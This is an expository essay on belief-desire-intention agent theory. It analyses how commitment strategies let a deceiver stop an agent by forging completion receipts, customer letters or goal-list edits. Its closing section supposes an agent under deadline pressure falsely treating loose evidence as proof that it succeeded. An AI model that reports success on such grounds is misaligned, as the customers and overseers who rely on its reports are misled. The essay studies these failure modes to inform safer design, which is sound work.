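# Deceiving agents about goal completion and the design of intention reconsideration policies

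## Intentions, goals and the belief that a task is done

In the philosophy of action and artificial intelligence, an intention is a goal or course of action that an agent has settled on and that then guides its planning and conduct. An agent, which may be a person, a robot or a computer program, also needs a way to drop its intentions. The most common way is to stop when it believes it has achieved the goal. A faulty sensor or a misleading message can make the agent believe this while the goal remains unmet, and it then stops just as it would after succeeding. Reconsideration is the reopening of a settled intention, and a reconsideration policy is a rule or habit that determines when an agent does this. Whether an agent discovers that it stopped too early depends a good deal on its reconsideration policy.

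The theory grew out of an exchange between philosophy and computer science in the 1980s and 1990s. The philosopher Michael Bratman had argued that intentions play a role in practical reasoning that beliefs and desires alone do not, and in 1988 Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack turned the argument into a design for a planning program. Fabrizio Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, calls this a notable case of a philosophical theory influencing a field of AI.

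### What intentions do that desires do not

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), Bratman holds that an intention involves a commitment to act, which even a predominant desire need not involve. An agent with an intention tends to keep it without reconsidering it, and reasons from it about what to do next. Someone may want above all else to leave a job and still be undecided about leaving. Once they decide, they stop considering whether to leave and start considering how and when.

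Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), gives two reasons for agents to settle some things in advance rather than decide each one as it comes up. Deliberation takes time and other resources, which may be short when it is time to act, so it helps to do some of it beforehand. Agents also have to coordinate with other people and with their own later selves. Bratman's example is a traveller who intends to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening, and whose spouse is making plans to meet the flight.

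That intention gives the traveller the problem of getting from the hotel to the airport. A plan may start out partial, but the traveller has to fill it in over time, in at least as much detail as the traveller believes it currently requires. The intention to fly, together with the traveller's other plans, also rules out some options. An afternoon limousine would reach the airport in time, but the traveller has arranged to see an old friend that afternoon, so the limousine is inadmissible. The traveller weighs speed and convenience against cost only for the remaining options, a cab and a bus.

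Agents also track whether their intentions succeed, and this role of intention matters most to deception about goal completion. In lecture slides on practical reasoning, Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) say that agents follow how their intentions are faring and are inclined to try again if an attempt fails. A traveller who misses one cab, for example, looks for another. In *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), Cohen and Levesque credit Bratman with three characteristic roles for intention and analyse them by specifying the conditions under which an agent can drop its goals. Bratman's 1992 summary has a slightly different emphasis. In it, an intention normally controls what the agent does once the agent sees that the time to act has come, and until then the agent leaves the intention alone by default.

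Tracking success requires both persistence and the ability to notice failure, since an agent that doesn't know it has failed will not try again. A traveller who gets into the wrong cab, believing it to be the one for the airport, has failed but will not look for the right one until something reveals the mistake.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions in a program

A BDI agent is one that its designers describe or build in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. Rao and Georgeff, in *BDI Agents* (1995), illustrate these with an air-traffic system that estimates arrival times, puts incoming aircraft in order and issues instructions to pilots. No single measurement gives the system the whole state of its surroundings (it receives wind readings from some aircraft, at some times and places), so it needs a component that stores the information and that it updates after each act of sensing. This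 component, which may be just a variable or a database, is its beliefs. Its desires are its objectives and their priorities, which can conflict. For example, landing two particular aircraft at 19:00 and 19:01 may be incompatible with maximizing runway throughput. Its intentions are the course of action it has currently chosen. Rao and Georgeff argue that the system needs to store this choice because choosing again at every step could take too long, while always running the chosen plan to the end would sometimes mean carrying out a plan that no longer suited the circumstances.

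In a footnote, they explain that they speak of beliefs rather than knowledge because the component only has to supply information on the *likely* state of the environment. A designer may have assumed that the sensors are accurate, for example, and in practice they sometimes aren't. They also observe that an agent can choose what to do with its intentions but has no direct control over its beliefs. So the agent can have a policy about how long to stay committed, but much of what it believes depends on its surroundings and on whoever supplies its readings and messages.

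### How an intention ends

Suppose an online shop tells a software agent to refund a customer who has returned a $60 coat. The goal is to have the $60 back on the customer's card. The agent can look up the order, send a refund request to the payment company's system, read the reply and write to the customer, but it cannot see the customer's bank account.

The refund is an achievement goal, a goal to bring about a condition that does not yet hold. It is complete when the money arrives. A maintenance goal is a goal to keep a condition true, such as never letting a refund request wait more than a day, and it has no natural end. False beliefs interfere with both kinds of goal, but the error is harder to correct with an achievement goal, because an agent that wrongly believes it has refunded the coat has no further reason to check. If the agent wrongly believes its queue is in order, it will do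 nothing about the queue for now, but it still has the goal and therefore a reason to check again, which may correct the belief.

An achievement goal ought to end in completion, but an intention can end in other ways. The agent may abandon the refund as impossible, say because the customer's card no longer exists and the shop has no other way to pay. The reason for the refund may disappear, because the customer writes to ask for the coat back instead of the money. Or the agent may forget, as when the instruction drops out of its working memory. When a task is completed, impossible or no longer needed, the agent drops the intention because of something it has come to believe. An agent that forgets has drawn no conclusion about its goal. If someone reminds it, it can pick the task up again, whereas an agent that mistakenly believes it succeeded will reply that it has already finished.

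Thomason (2016), in *The Little Nell Problem*, gives a longer list of seven grounds on which an agent should drop an intention. Besides achievement and impossibility, it includes a better opportunity, new information that removes the reason for wanting the goal, a conflict with a more important goal, the loss of a belief on which the intention crucially depended, and the discovery that the goal will come about anyway. Thomason describes impossibility as a judgement (the agent *deems* the goal impossible) but achievement as a fact. This is fine as a description of when it would be good to stop, but it needs correcting as a rule for an agent to follow, because the agent can act only on its belief that it has achieved the goal.

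In 1982 the computer scientist Drew McDermott devised the puzzle in Thomason's title, in which an agent's belief leads him to drop an intention he should have kept. Dudley Doright learns that Little Nell is tied to the railway tracks and a train is coming. He has time to save her and forms the intention to do so. Because he is confident in his resolve, he also comes to believe that she will be rescued. A moment later he reviews his plans, sees no point in intending something that will happen anyway, and drops the intention, so the train kills Nell.

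Nobody lied to Dudley. His belief that Nell would be safe rested on his own intention, and it became false when he gave the intention up. Thomason's repair is a test about what would happen otherwise: drop an intention as unnecessary only if you believe that the goal would come about even if you acted on no plan to achieve it. If Dudley made breakfast, Nell would die, so the rescue stands. Alex, who intends to buy beer for the weekend and then hears that a visiting friend will bring some, may drop the errand. The test works well against beliefs that lean on the agent's own plans, but it gives Alex no protection if the friend is unreliable, because what Alex believes about the friend passes the test whether or not it is true. (The puzzle also needs the premise that whoever intends something believes it will happen. Not everyone grants this. The Stanford Encyclopedia has the example of a person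 who intends to mail the bills on the way to work but, knowing how forgetful they are, does not believe that they will.)

### Achieved, and believed achieved

Dudley was wrong about the future, but the refund agent can be wrong about whether the refund has already happened, which should be easier to establish. The money may or may not have gone back, and the agent may or may not believe that it has, so there are four possible cases.

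| | The agent believes the refund is complete | The agent does not believe the refund is complete |
|---|---|---|
| **The customer has the money** | Known success: the agent stops, rightly | Unnoticed success: the agent keeps working and may pay twice |
| **The customer does not have the money** | False completion belief: the agent stops and the customer goes unpaid | Unfinished work: the agent keeps trying, rightly |

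The right-hand column covers both an agent that believes the money has not gone back and one that has no belief either way. Unnoticed success might happen if the payment company sends the money but its reply gets lost. The agent sees no confirmation and sends the request again, and the customer may end up with $120.

Donald Davidson gave a well-known example of this kind of success. A man presses hard as he writes through carbon paper, intending to make ten legible copies. He may be intentionally making all ten without believing that he is; in Davidson's words, "all he knows is that he is trying". Davidson wanted to show that a person can do something intentionally without knowing that they are doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports several replies. Some philosophers say that the man intends only to try. Others say that he does know he is making ten copies, since a person can be making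 something without being sure that the first attempt will succeed. Still others note that belief comes in degrees, so forming an intention may make a person more confident without making them certain.

The dispute can stay open here, because both sides can agree on whether the tenth copy is legible. The pen may feel the same in the man's hand whether it is or not. Suppose that he is more confident and that the last sheet has stayed blank. He puts down his pen believing that he has ten copies when he has nine. He could discover the truth by lifting the pages whether he was confident or doubtful, but he has a reason to lift them only if he is doubtful.

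The confident copier has a false completion belief because he believes that he has achieved his goal when he has not. The refund agent could form such a belief in several ways. The payment system might reply that it has accepted the request, and the agent might conclude that the customer has been paid, although the transfer later fails. Another agent might mistakenly report that it has already dealt with the order. Both of these would be accidents, but someone who wants the customer to go unpaid might also deceive the agent by forging a confirmation. In each case the agent stops because it believes the refund is complete, just as it would after a real refund.

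Unnoticed success is also a problem, and a shop that often paid twice would want to fix it. But an agent that does not yet believe it has finished still has a reason to look for evidence. It may query the payment system again or ask the customer, and an accurate answer will correct its belief. An agent that falsely believes it has finished no longer has that reason. Unless it routinely checks finished work, the correction has to come from outside, perhaps as an angry message from the customer a week later.

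Telling the agent to stop only when the customer really has the money would not help, because the agent can judge this only from its beliefs. If it wrongly believes the customer has the money, it will stop too soon even while following the instruction as faithfully as it can. A designer can change what evidence the agent gathers, how much of it the agent requires, and what happens after it stops, but the agent must still rely on its beliefs. A stopping rule that refers only to those beliefs leaves open what protects the goal when they are false.

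## The rules by which a committed agent may drop a goal

The refund agent stops work because it believes that the customer has the money. Cohen and Levesque, and soon after them Rao and Georgeff, wrote rules of this kind in formal logic, so readers can check exactly where each rule depends on the agent's beliefs. A commitment strategy is a rule about how long an agent keeps an intention. Strategies differ in their release conditions, which are the conditions, usually beliefs, on which the agent may drop the intention.

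### The persistent goal

Cohen and Levesque build intention out of a persistent goal, which is a goal that an agent keeps until it believes either that it has achieved the goal or that the goal is forever impossible. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restates their definition, with x for the agent and p for the condition it wants to bring about:

```
(P-GOAL x p) ≡ all three of the following:

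  goal:         (GOAL x (LATER p))
  belief:       (BEL x ¬p)
  persistence:  [BEFORE ((BEL x p) ∨ (BEL x □¬p))
                        ¬(GOAL x (LATER p))]
```

The sign ≡ means "is defined as", and ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". Let x be the refund agent and p the condition that the customer has the $60 back.

(GOAL x (LATER p)) means that agent x has the goal that p be true later. LATER p is short for ¬p ∧ ◇p, which means that p is false now and will eventually be true. (BEL x ¬p) means that the agent believes the customer does not have the money yet. Together, the goal and the belief make the refund an achievement goal.

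The BEFORE clause makes the goal persistent. BEFORE a b means that if b ever comes true, a has come true by then. Here, b means that the agent no longer has the goal, and a means that the agent believes either p or □¬p. The symbol □ means "always", so □¬p says that the customer will never have the money. The agent may not drop its goal until it has acquired one of these beliefs.

Every p in the definition appears inside a belief or a goal, so whether the customer really has the money does not affect whether the agent has followed the rule. Ordinary-language versions can hide this, as Thomason's list did. Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015), in *BDI Logics*, explain that the agent keeps the goal until it is "either fulfilled or believed to be out of reach", but their formula refers to the agent's beliefs in both cases.

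So far the definition only permits the agent to drop the goal once it believes p, but another of Cohen and Levesque's assumptions means that it must. In their logic, an agent believes whatever is true in all the possible worlds that fit its beliefs, and it has as a goal whatever is true in all the worlds it has chosen to aim for. Their realism assumption requires the chosen worlds to be among those that fit its beliefs. If the refund agent comes to believe that the customer has the money, then the customer has it in every world that fits the agent's beliefs, and therefore in every chosen world. But the goal LATER p requires that the customer not have it yet in any chosen world. Both can't be true, so the agent loses the goal. The same reasoning applies if it comes to believe that the customer will never have the money.

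Doubt about completion does not allow the agent to drop the goal. Suppose the payment company replies that it has accepted the request, and the agent becomes unsure whether the money has arrived. It no longer believes that p is false, but it does not believe that p is true either, so under the BEFORE clause it must keep the goal. To stop this agent by deceiving it about completion, a deceiver has to make it believe that p is true.

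On this theory, an intention to act is a persistent goal to have believed that one was about to do the action and then immediately done it. An agent may therefore drop an intention under the same conditions as any other persistent goal.

Meyer and colleagues also describe a variant by Herzig and Longin, who replace the goal that p be true with the goal that the agent come to believe p. They argue that an agent eventually has to give up its intentions and can give one up as achieved only if it believes it has succeeded. Their example is a general who sends a message and believes he will never learn whether it arrived. He cannot have the goal that it arrive on Herzig and Longin's definition, but he can on Cohen and Levesque's, even though he expects never to be able to drop it as achieved.

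It seems more natural for the general to want his message to arrive whether or not he will hear of it, and deception makes the variant look worse. If the refund agent's goal is to believe that the customer has the money, a forged confirmation achieves that goal. The deceived agent is then right that it has achieved its goal, even though the customer is still waiting for $60.

Herzig and Longin make another change that is better justified. Cohen and Levesque require an agent to believe that p is false before it can adopt the goal, whereas Herzig and Longin require only that it lack the belief that p is true. An agent that takes over a half-finished case may not know whether a colleague has already sent the refund, and it should still be able to adopt the goal.

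### Goals that depend on a reason

A persistent goal has no release condition for a change of circumstances. If the customer writes to ask for the coat back instead of the money, the refund is still possible and still undone, so the agent has to go on with it. Cohen and Levesque therefore also allow a goal to depend on a reason, q. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, give this version, which they say differs slightly from the one in the longer article of the same year:

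```
(PGOAL x p q) ≡ (BEL x ¬p) ∧ (GOAL x ◇p)
              ∧ (UNTIL [(BEL x p) ∨ (BEL x □¬p) ∨ (BEL x ¬q)]
                       (GOAL x ◇p))
```

UNTIL a b means that b stays true until a is true. The new release condition is (BEL x ¬q), the agent's belief that the reason q no longer holds. For example, if q is "the customer wants the money", the agent may drop the refund goal when it believes that the customer no longer wants the money. An agent with such a goal has a relativised commitment. Cohen and Levesque call an agent fanatically committed if it has only the original two release conditions.

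Meyer and colleagues illustrate the extra condition with a student who comes home late without a key and plans to climb over the wall, but drops the plan when another student opens the door. Meyer and colleagues write the condition as a fact (the door is open), while Levesque and colleagues write it as a belief. In the story this makes no difference, because the student sees the door open. But if the door opened out of sight, the student would keep climbing, and if someone falsely shouted that it was open, the student would climb down. The belief version describes what the student would do in all these cases.

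Levesque and colleagues often take the reason q to be another goal, so an agent's goals can form a chain in which it pursues each goal for the sake of the one above it. For example, the refund agent might want to send a payment request in order to refund the coat, and to refund the coat in order to settle the customer's complaint. Such an agent may drop a goal when it finds that it has achieved one higher in the chain.

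Suppose someone falsely marks the complaint as settled. The agent then drops the goal of settling it. Levesque and colleagues assume that agents know their own goals, so the agent also believes it no longer has the goal that the refund was meant to serve. It may therefore drop the refund, and then the payment request, even though it correctly believes that the customer does not have the money. A false belief that one goal is complete can thus end work on several other goals that the agent was not mistaken about.

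In a footnote, Levesque and colleagues suggest that a changing set of priorities would work better, since an agent could then drop a goal that conflicted with a more important one. This would give designers a more sensible way to retire goals, but a deceiver could then also target the agent's beliefs about whether goals conflict.

### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) treat intention as a basic attitude alongside belief and goal, whereas Cohen and Levesque had defined it in terms of other concepts. This lets Rao and Georgeff vary the rule for dropping an intention without changing their account of what an intention is.

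They also picture time as a tree. From the present moment many paths lead into the future, depending on what the agent does and what happens around it. Something is *optional* if it is true on at least one of these paths and *inevitable* if it is true on all of them. So optional ◇φ means that on some path φ eventually comes true, or more simply that φ is still attainable. (They write φ for the object of the intention, where Cohen and Levesque write p.) Their three axioms of commitment are:

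```
Blind
INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) →
  inevitable( INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U BEL(φ) )

Single-minded
INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) →
  inevitable( INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U
              (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ)) )

Open-minded
INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) →
  inevitable( INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U
              (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ)) )
```

The arrow means "if … then", and U means "until". In all three formulas, the agent starts out intending φ to come about eventually, whatever path the world takes. The part after the arrow specifies how long the agent must keep that intention.

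A blind agent keeps an intention to achieve φ until it believes φ. A single-minded agent keeps the intention until it believes φ or no longer believes that φ is attainable. An open-minded agent keeps it until it believes φ or no longer has an attainable φ among its goals. In each case Rao and Georgeff use a weak "until", which does not guarantee that the release condition ever comes true. If it never does, the agent keeps the intention forever.

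In their 1995 paper, Rao and Georgeff describe an air-traffic system in which the scheduling agent follows the single-minded strategy. The agent works out an order of arrival and stays committed to it until it believes that all the aircraft have landed in sequence, or until it does not believe that the next aircraft can meet its assigned time. If the wind changes but every aircraft can still arrive on schedule, the agent keeps its order, whereas classical decision theory would have it recalculate the whole sequence.

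Designers can mix the strategies. Rao and Georgeff favour an agent that is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. A refund agent of this type could drop the refund if the shop no longer wanted it made, but once it had chosen to pay by card, it would keep to that method as long as it believed the method could work.

### The completion belief is in every rule

A more stubborn strategy does not make an agent harder to deceive about completion. Under all three axioms, an agent that has an intention keeps it until a release condition R holds. For the blind agent, R is BEL(φ) alone. For the single-minded and open-minded agents, R is BEL(φ) *or* something else. Believing φ is therefore enough to make R true in all three cases.

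An agent in this logic can believe φ when φ is false. Rao and Georgeff adopt a standard set of principles for belief, on which an agent's beliefs are consistent and the agent knows what it does and doesn't believe. Consistency prevents the refund agent from believing both that the customer has the money and that the customer does not, but it allows the agent to believe only the false one. Self-knowledge doesn't correct the error, because an agent that examines its own beliefs will confirm that it believes the customer has the money. One of their axioms ties belief to events, but it requires only that the agent be aware that an elementary action has taken place, not that it know whether the action succeeded.

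An agent that falsely believes it has completed its goal therefore meets every strategy's release condition. Moving from open-minded to single-minded commitment, or from single-minded to blind, changes only the part of R after the "or". In Cohen and Levesque's definitions, (BEL x p) is also a release condition, whether or not the definition includes a reason q.

A designer could protect the agent by making false completion beliefs rarer, but that would mean changing how the agent forms beliefs, which the commitment axioms do not cover. The axioms also do not cover how often the agent re-examines its intentions, which is the difference between what the literature calls bold and cautious agents.

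There is some room in the word "may". Rao and Georgeff's axioms specify how long an agent must keep an intention, and none of them requires it to drop the intention the moment it believes φ. An agent could believe that the refund was complete, keep the intention for another day while it checked with the bank, and still satisfy whichever axiom it followed. (Cohen and Levesque's agent has no such latitude, because under realism the completion belief and the goal cannot coexist.)

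The program outlined in Rao and Georgeff's 1995 paper runs in a loop. Near the end of each cycle, after collecting any new events, it drops the desires and intentions that have succeeded and then those that have become impossible. If a forged confirmation arrived during a cycle and the program believed it, the program could drop the intention before the next cycle began. If it later learned that the confirmation was false, no commitment axiom would require it to take up the intention again, because the axioms govern only how long an agent keeps an intention it still has.

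Levesque and colleagues knew that their agents would make mistakes of this kind. They describe the agents' beliefs as neither complete nor correct, and they give an example in which a mistake about completion breaks up a convoy. Driver A is leading driver B until B knows the way home. B has car trouble and pulls over. A concludes that B must now know the way, and drives on. Nobody has deceived A, who misread why B pulled over, but the false completion belief makes A stop leading, just as a true one would.

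Their remedy is a joint commitment. If A and B are jointly committed to the convoy, a driver who privately concludes that the convoy has done its job acquires the goal of making this mutually believed. A can't drive off without telling B that the job is done, and B can then reply that it isn't.

In the refund example, the agent and the shop's bookkeeping agent would have to agree that the money had gone out before either closed the case. This would catch many errors made by only one agent. It would fail if a forged confirmation convinced them both, because the joint commitment also ends with a belief, in this case a mutual one. Levesque and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that team members can always eventually reach the correct mutual belief, which a deceiver would have reason to prevent.

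### Other ways to mislead a committed agent

The strategies do differ in how they respond to other false information. Suppose the refund is possible and the customer wants it but has not received it. The agent then gets one of four misleading messages. The first is a forged receipt showing that the $60 has arrived. The second is a vague notice that the customer's card may no longer accept refunds, which leaves the agent unsure whether a refund is possible at all. The third is a firmer notice that convinces the agent that the card is closed and there is no other way to pay. The fourth is a letter in the customer's name asking for the coat back instead of the money.

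| Strategy | False completion: the forged receipt | Doubt about feasibility: the vague notice | False belief in impossibility: the firm notice | False loss of reason: the forged letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Blind** | May stop | Keeps going | Keeps going | Keeps going |
| **Persistent goal, no stated reason** | Stops | Keeps going | Stops | Keeps going |
| **Persistent goal with a reason** | Stops | Keeps going | Stops | May stop |
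| **Single-minded** | May stop | Stops | Stops | Keeps going |
| **Open-minded** | May stop | Stops | Stops | Stops, if the goal lapses with the reason |

"Stops" means the agent cannot keep the goal or intention without violating the other principles of its theory, and "may stop" means the rule permits it to stop. An agent that always used this permission, as Rao and Georgeff's program does, would stop in both cases.

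The blind agent stops only for the forged receipt, not for the forged letter or either notice. After either notice, it keeps sending refund requests, and the customer gets the money because the card works. This persistence helps the customer here only because the other messages are false.

The agent with a persistent goal and no stated reason also ignores the letter. It keeps going after the vague notice because it is not yet convinced that the refund is impossible, but it stops after the firm one. Adding a reason to the goal lets the agent respond properly to customers who really have changed their minds, but it also lets someone who wants the customer to go unpaid stop the agent by forging a letter.

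The single-minded agent drops its goal even for the vague notice, because its axiom has ¬BEL(optional ◇φ), which only requires it to stop believing that the refund is attainable. Cohen and Levesque's corresponding condition, (BEL x □¬p), requires the agent to believe that the refund will never happen.

In possible-worlds terms, an agent believes something only if it is true in every world that fits its beliefs. To make the single-minded agent drop its goal, a deceiver only has to get it to accept as possible one world in which no route leads to a refund. To make Cohen and Levesque's agent drop the goal as impossible, the deceiver has to rule out every world in which the refund comes through. Making an agent doubt that a goal is achievable is usually easier than convincing it that the goal is impossible, so the single-minded agent is the easier target.

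The single-minded agent, however, copes better than Cohen and Levesque's agent when a goal is hopeless but nobody can prove it. If the payment system has not responded for a month, the single-minded agent may well stop believing that the refund is attainable and hand the case to a person. Cohen and Levesque's agent would carry on, because a month without a response does not prove that the system will never respond.

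Rao and Georgeff don't address this difference when they compare the two theories. They say that, if the agent's beliefs are all true, a fanatically committed agent corresponds to a single-minded one, and an agent with a relativised commitment corresponds to an open-minded one. That condition rules out the false receipt and the firm notice, but it still allows doubt, because an agent whose beliefs are all true may have no belief about whether the card accepts refunds.

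The open-minded agent stops for the forged letter if the letter causes its goal to lapse. Rao and Georgeff's axiom does not specify what makes a goal lapse. In a well-designed agent it would be a belief, such as the belief that the customer wants the coat. But the axiom allows the agent to stop whenever the goal is absent, whatever the cause. A deceiver with access to the agent's list of goals could therefore free it to stop by removing the refund from the list, without changing any of its beliefs about the refund.

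It may be less obvious why the open-minded agent should stop for the vague notice, since its axiom doesn't mention feasibility as a separate release condition. The link is an axiom that Rao and Georgeff call belief-goal compatibility. Applied to the present case, it is:

```
GOAL(optional ◇φ) → BEL(optional ◇φ)
```

If the agent has an attainable refund as its goal, it believes that the refund is attainable. So when the vague notice removes that belief, the agent no longer has the goal, which meets the open-minded release condition. The same reasoning applies to any φ. Whatever allows the single-minded agent to stop therefore also allows the open-minded agent to stop, and the open-minded agent can stop in some cases where the single-minded agent cannot, such as after the forged letter.

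A blind agent drops a goal only when it believes the goal is complete. Single-minded and open-minded agents also drop goals on that belief, but they have other release conditions too. A single-minded agent can therefore be misled into stopping in more ways than a blind agent, and an open-minded agent in more ways than a single-minded one.

This ordering depends on the compatibility axiom, which Rao and Georgeff do not require of every agent. Their 1995 paper lists a weaker alternative, under which an agent with a goal need only not believe that the goal is bound to fail. An open-minded agent could then be unsure whether the refund was attainable and still have it as a goal. It would keep going after the vague notice, when a single-minded agent would be free to stop, but it would still stop after the firm notice. A designer worried about false alarms might reasonably prefer this kind of agent.

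### What blind commitment costs

Blind commitment may make an agent harder to mislead because it has fewer release conditions, but the agent cannot drop a goal just because it is impossible. Suppose the firm notice is true, and the refund is impossible because the customer's card is closed and there is no other way to pay. A single-minded agent that learns this stops and can tell someone, while a blind agent has to keep its intention until it believes the customer has the money.

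If the agent never comes to believe that the refund is complete, it keeps the intention forever, and the shop pays for an endless series of failed requests. If it does eventually come to believe this, the belief will be false, because the refund is impossible.

Rao and Georgeff's basic system includes an axiom against endless procrastination, which requires an agent to give up every intention sooner or later. If an agent obeys this axiom and may drop an intention only when it believes it has achieved it, then intending something impossible must eventually lead it to believe, falsely, that it has succeeded, even if nobody tries to deceive it.

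Blind commitment also distorts the agent's other beliefs. In the same system, an agent can intend only what it has as a goal, and the compatibility axiom requires it to believe that the goal is attainable. The blind agent must therefore believe that the refund is possible for as long as it intends the refund. If it accepted the news about the card, it would lose the intention, which its strategy forbids. This is why Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe the blind agent as one that "denies any changes to its beliefs or desires" that would conflict with its commitments. In the table, the blind agent resisted the false notices about the card by refusing to believe them, and it would refuse to believe a true notice too.

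This may be acceptable for a short task that is almost always possible, but it works poorly for refunds, since customers do close their cards. The shop's staff would also find the agent hard to stop. If they told it truthfully that the card no longer existed or that the customer had changed their mind, it would keep sending requests. Short of switching it off, they could stop it only by making it believe that the customer had the money.

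## Why commitment secures success only when beliefs are true

A refund agent that will not give up until the customer has the money should eventually get the customer the money, provided it is right when it believes it has finished. Cohen and Levesque proved a theorem to roughly this effect and Rao and Georgeff proved several, and all of their proofs require that belief to be true.

### From persistence to eventualities

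Cohen and Levesque called their theorem "From persistence to eventualities". In Creel's notation, with labels added, it is:

```
persistence:   (P-GOAL x p)
competence:    □(COMPETENT x p)
possibility:   ¬[BEFORE (BEL x □¬p) ¬(GOAL x (LATER p))]

therefore:     ◇p
```

The persistence premise is that agent x has a persistent goal that p, where p is, as before, the condition that the customer has the $60 back.

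An agent is competent about p if p is true whenever the agent believes it. The □ means this holds now and at all later times, so whenever the agent believes that the customer has the money, the customer has it. Competence in this sense has little to do with skill. An agent that handles refunds badly still counts as competent about the refund being complete if it never believes that the refund is complete, because it then never believes this falsely.

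The possibility premise is harder to read because it negates a BEFORE clause. It requires the agent to drop the goal at some moment without having believed by then that the customer will never get the money.

Cohen and Levesque assume that every agent eventually drops every achievement goal, an assumption they call "no infinite persistence." Given this assumption, an agent meets the possibility premise as long as it never comes to believe that the refund is impossible.

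Suppose the agent has dropped the goal without having believed the refund impossible. Since the goal was persistent, the agent must by then have believed either that the customer had the money or that the customer would never have it. The possibility premise rules out the second belief, so the agent believed that the customer had the money. By competence, the customer did have the money at that time, so p has come true.

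The persistence and possibility premises concern only the agent's goals and beliefs. Only the competence premise connects those goals and beliefs to the customer's bank account, and a small model shows what happens without it.

Suppose there are two possible histories. In the actual history, the customer never gets the money. In the imagined history, the money arrives at time 1. The agent believes throughout that it is in the imagined history, which is also the history it aims for.

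| Time | Event | Customer has the money | The agent believes | The agent has the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | The agent has just sent the request | No | The money has not arrived but will | Yes |
| **1** | A forged receipt arrives | No | The money has arrived | No |
| **2 onwards** | Nothing further | No | The money has arrived | No |

The agent has a persistent goal at time 0, and when it drops the goal at time 1, it believes p, as the definition requires. It never believes that the refund is impossible. It also respects Cohen and Levesque's other assumptions about goals, since it doesn't persist forever and aims only for a history that it believes possible. Yet p is false at every moment. Competence is the only premise that fails, because the agent has a single false belief that the goal has been achieved.

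A forged notice that the customer's card is closed would instead make the agent wrongly believe that the customer will never have the money. That belief violates the possibility premise, but not competence about p, which covers only the belief that p is true. The theorem therefore does not guarantee success for an agent deceived by either kind of forgery.

### Believing φ and achieving φ

Rao and Georgeff separate the part of the argument about belief from the part about the world. For a blind agent, their Theorem 1 is:

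```
INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable(◇BEL(φ))
```

If the agent intends φ to come about, it will eventually believe φ on every future path. The axiom of blind commitment implies that on each path the agent either comes to believe φ or keeps its intention forever. The axiom against endless procrastination rules out the second possibility.

Single-minded and open-minded agents can drop an intention to achieve φ for reasons other than believing φ, so the theorem needs an extra premise for each. Until it believes φ, the single-minded agent must keep believing that φ is attainable, and the open-minded agent must keep an attainable φ among its goals.

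In the conclusion of Theorem 1, φ still stands inside BEL. Theorem 2 gets it out by adding an axiom of true beliefs:

```
BEL(φ) → φ
```

With this axiom, agents of all three types inevitably achieve φ itself. Rao and Georgeff call such an agent competent, a term they take from Cohen and Levesque. Cohen and Levesque's theorem requires the agent to be right about only one condition, whereas the axiom of true beliefs requires everything the agent believes to be true.

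Rao and Georgeff concede that real agents will often find this difficult, since it requires true beliefs about whether their intentions will be realised. The axiom also affects which intentions an agent can adopt. In their basic system, an agent intends only what it believes to be attainable, so if all its beliefs are true, everything it intends is attainable. It would never start on a refund to a customer whom the shop had no way to pay.

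They therefore suggest limiting the axiom to beliefs about the present, or to beliefs about primitive actions, which the agent can perform directly. They call the resulting agents "less omniscient" and maintain that these agents will also inevitably achieve their intentions.

Limiting the axiom to beliefs about the present helps a great deal when nobody is trying to deceive the agent. A refund agent may be reliable about which payments have arrived even if it has no idea whether the payment company will be working tomorrow. But the belief that the customer has the money is also about the present, and a forged receipt can lead the agent to hold it when it is false. Because the proof uses only the truth of this completion belief, a deceiver can make the weaker axiom fail in the same way as the stronger one.

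Limiting the axiom to primitive actions protects a different, smaller goal. If the agent intended only to send a payment request, and is always right about what it has sent, it can safely stop once it believes it has sent one. But the axiom no longer covers whether the customer has the money, because that is not one of the agent's actions. Even a true belief that it has acted may not be enough, since the attempt may have failed.

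Rao and Georgeff themselves objected that these theorems' extra premises for single-minded and open-minded agents are conditions the agent cannot enforce. For example, it can't ensure that it will keep believing the refund is attainable. For the single-minded agent, Theorem 3 replaces that premise with the assumptions that the agent performs only actions it intends and preserves its beliefs about φ through each of them. If it expects, before sending a request, that the refund will still be attainable afterwards, it will believe so once the request is sent. Rao and Georgeff think this is reasonable in a world without surprises.

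They also use Theorem 3 to explain why their agents would not repeat Dudley Doright's mistake. An agent in their logic also believes the theorem, so it can work out that its success depends on continuing to act as it intends.

Even so, Theorem 3 shows only that the agent will come to believe φ. φ itself follows only if the agent is also competent, meaning that its beliefs about φ are true. The theorem excludes surprises such as a vague notice about the customer's card, but it does not necessarily exclude a forged receipt, because the agent already expected the money to arrive and the receipt makes it believe that this has happened.

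### Goals that cannot be achieved

Theorem 1 does not assume that φ is possible. Rao and Georgeff do not pursue this, but it follows that a blind agent that intends something impossible will, on every path, eventually believe falsely that it has achieved it. This corollary generalizes the case of the blind agent and the closed card.

Requiring the agent's present beliefs to be true does not solve the problem. The agent would have to believe φ, and that belief would have to be true, but φ cannot be true. The axioms can avoid this contradiction only by ruling out such an agent, so that a blind agent with true beliefs about the present never intends anything impossible. But adopting these axioms does not stop a shop's customers from closing their cards. If the shop builds an agent to these axioms and a card closes, the agent will break one of them. It may keep trying forever, stop without believing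 that it has finished, or come to believe something false.

The design of the rest of the system affects which of these happens. Suppose the shop sets a deadline for every case and lets its agent close a case only by recording the refund as complete. The agent may then neither run forever nor admit failure. If it also forms beliefs from loose evidence, such as a reply that the payment company has received its request, it can satisfy both rules by treating that reply as proof of payment. A designer who forbids an agent both to fail and to continue therefore leaves it no acceptable outcome except believing that it has succeeded. The logic does not show that a real program would treat the reply as proof, and how often language-model agents do this has to be measured.

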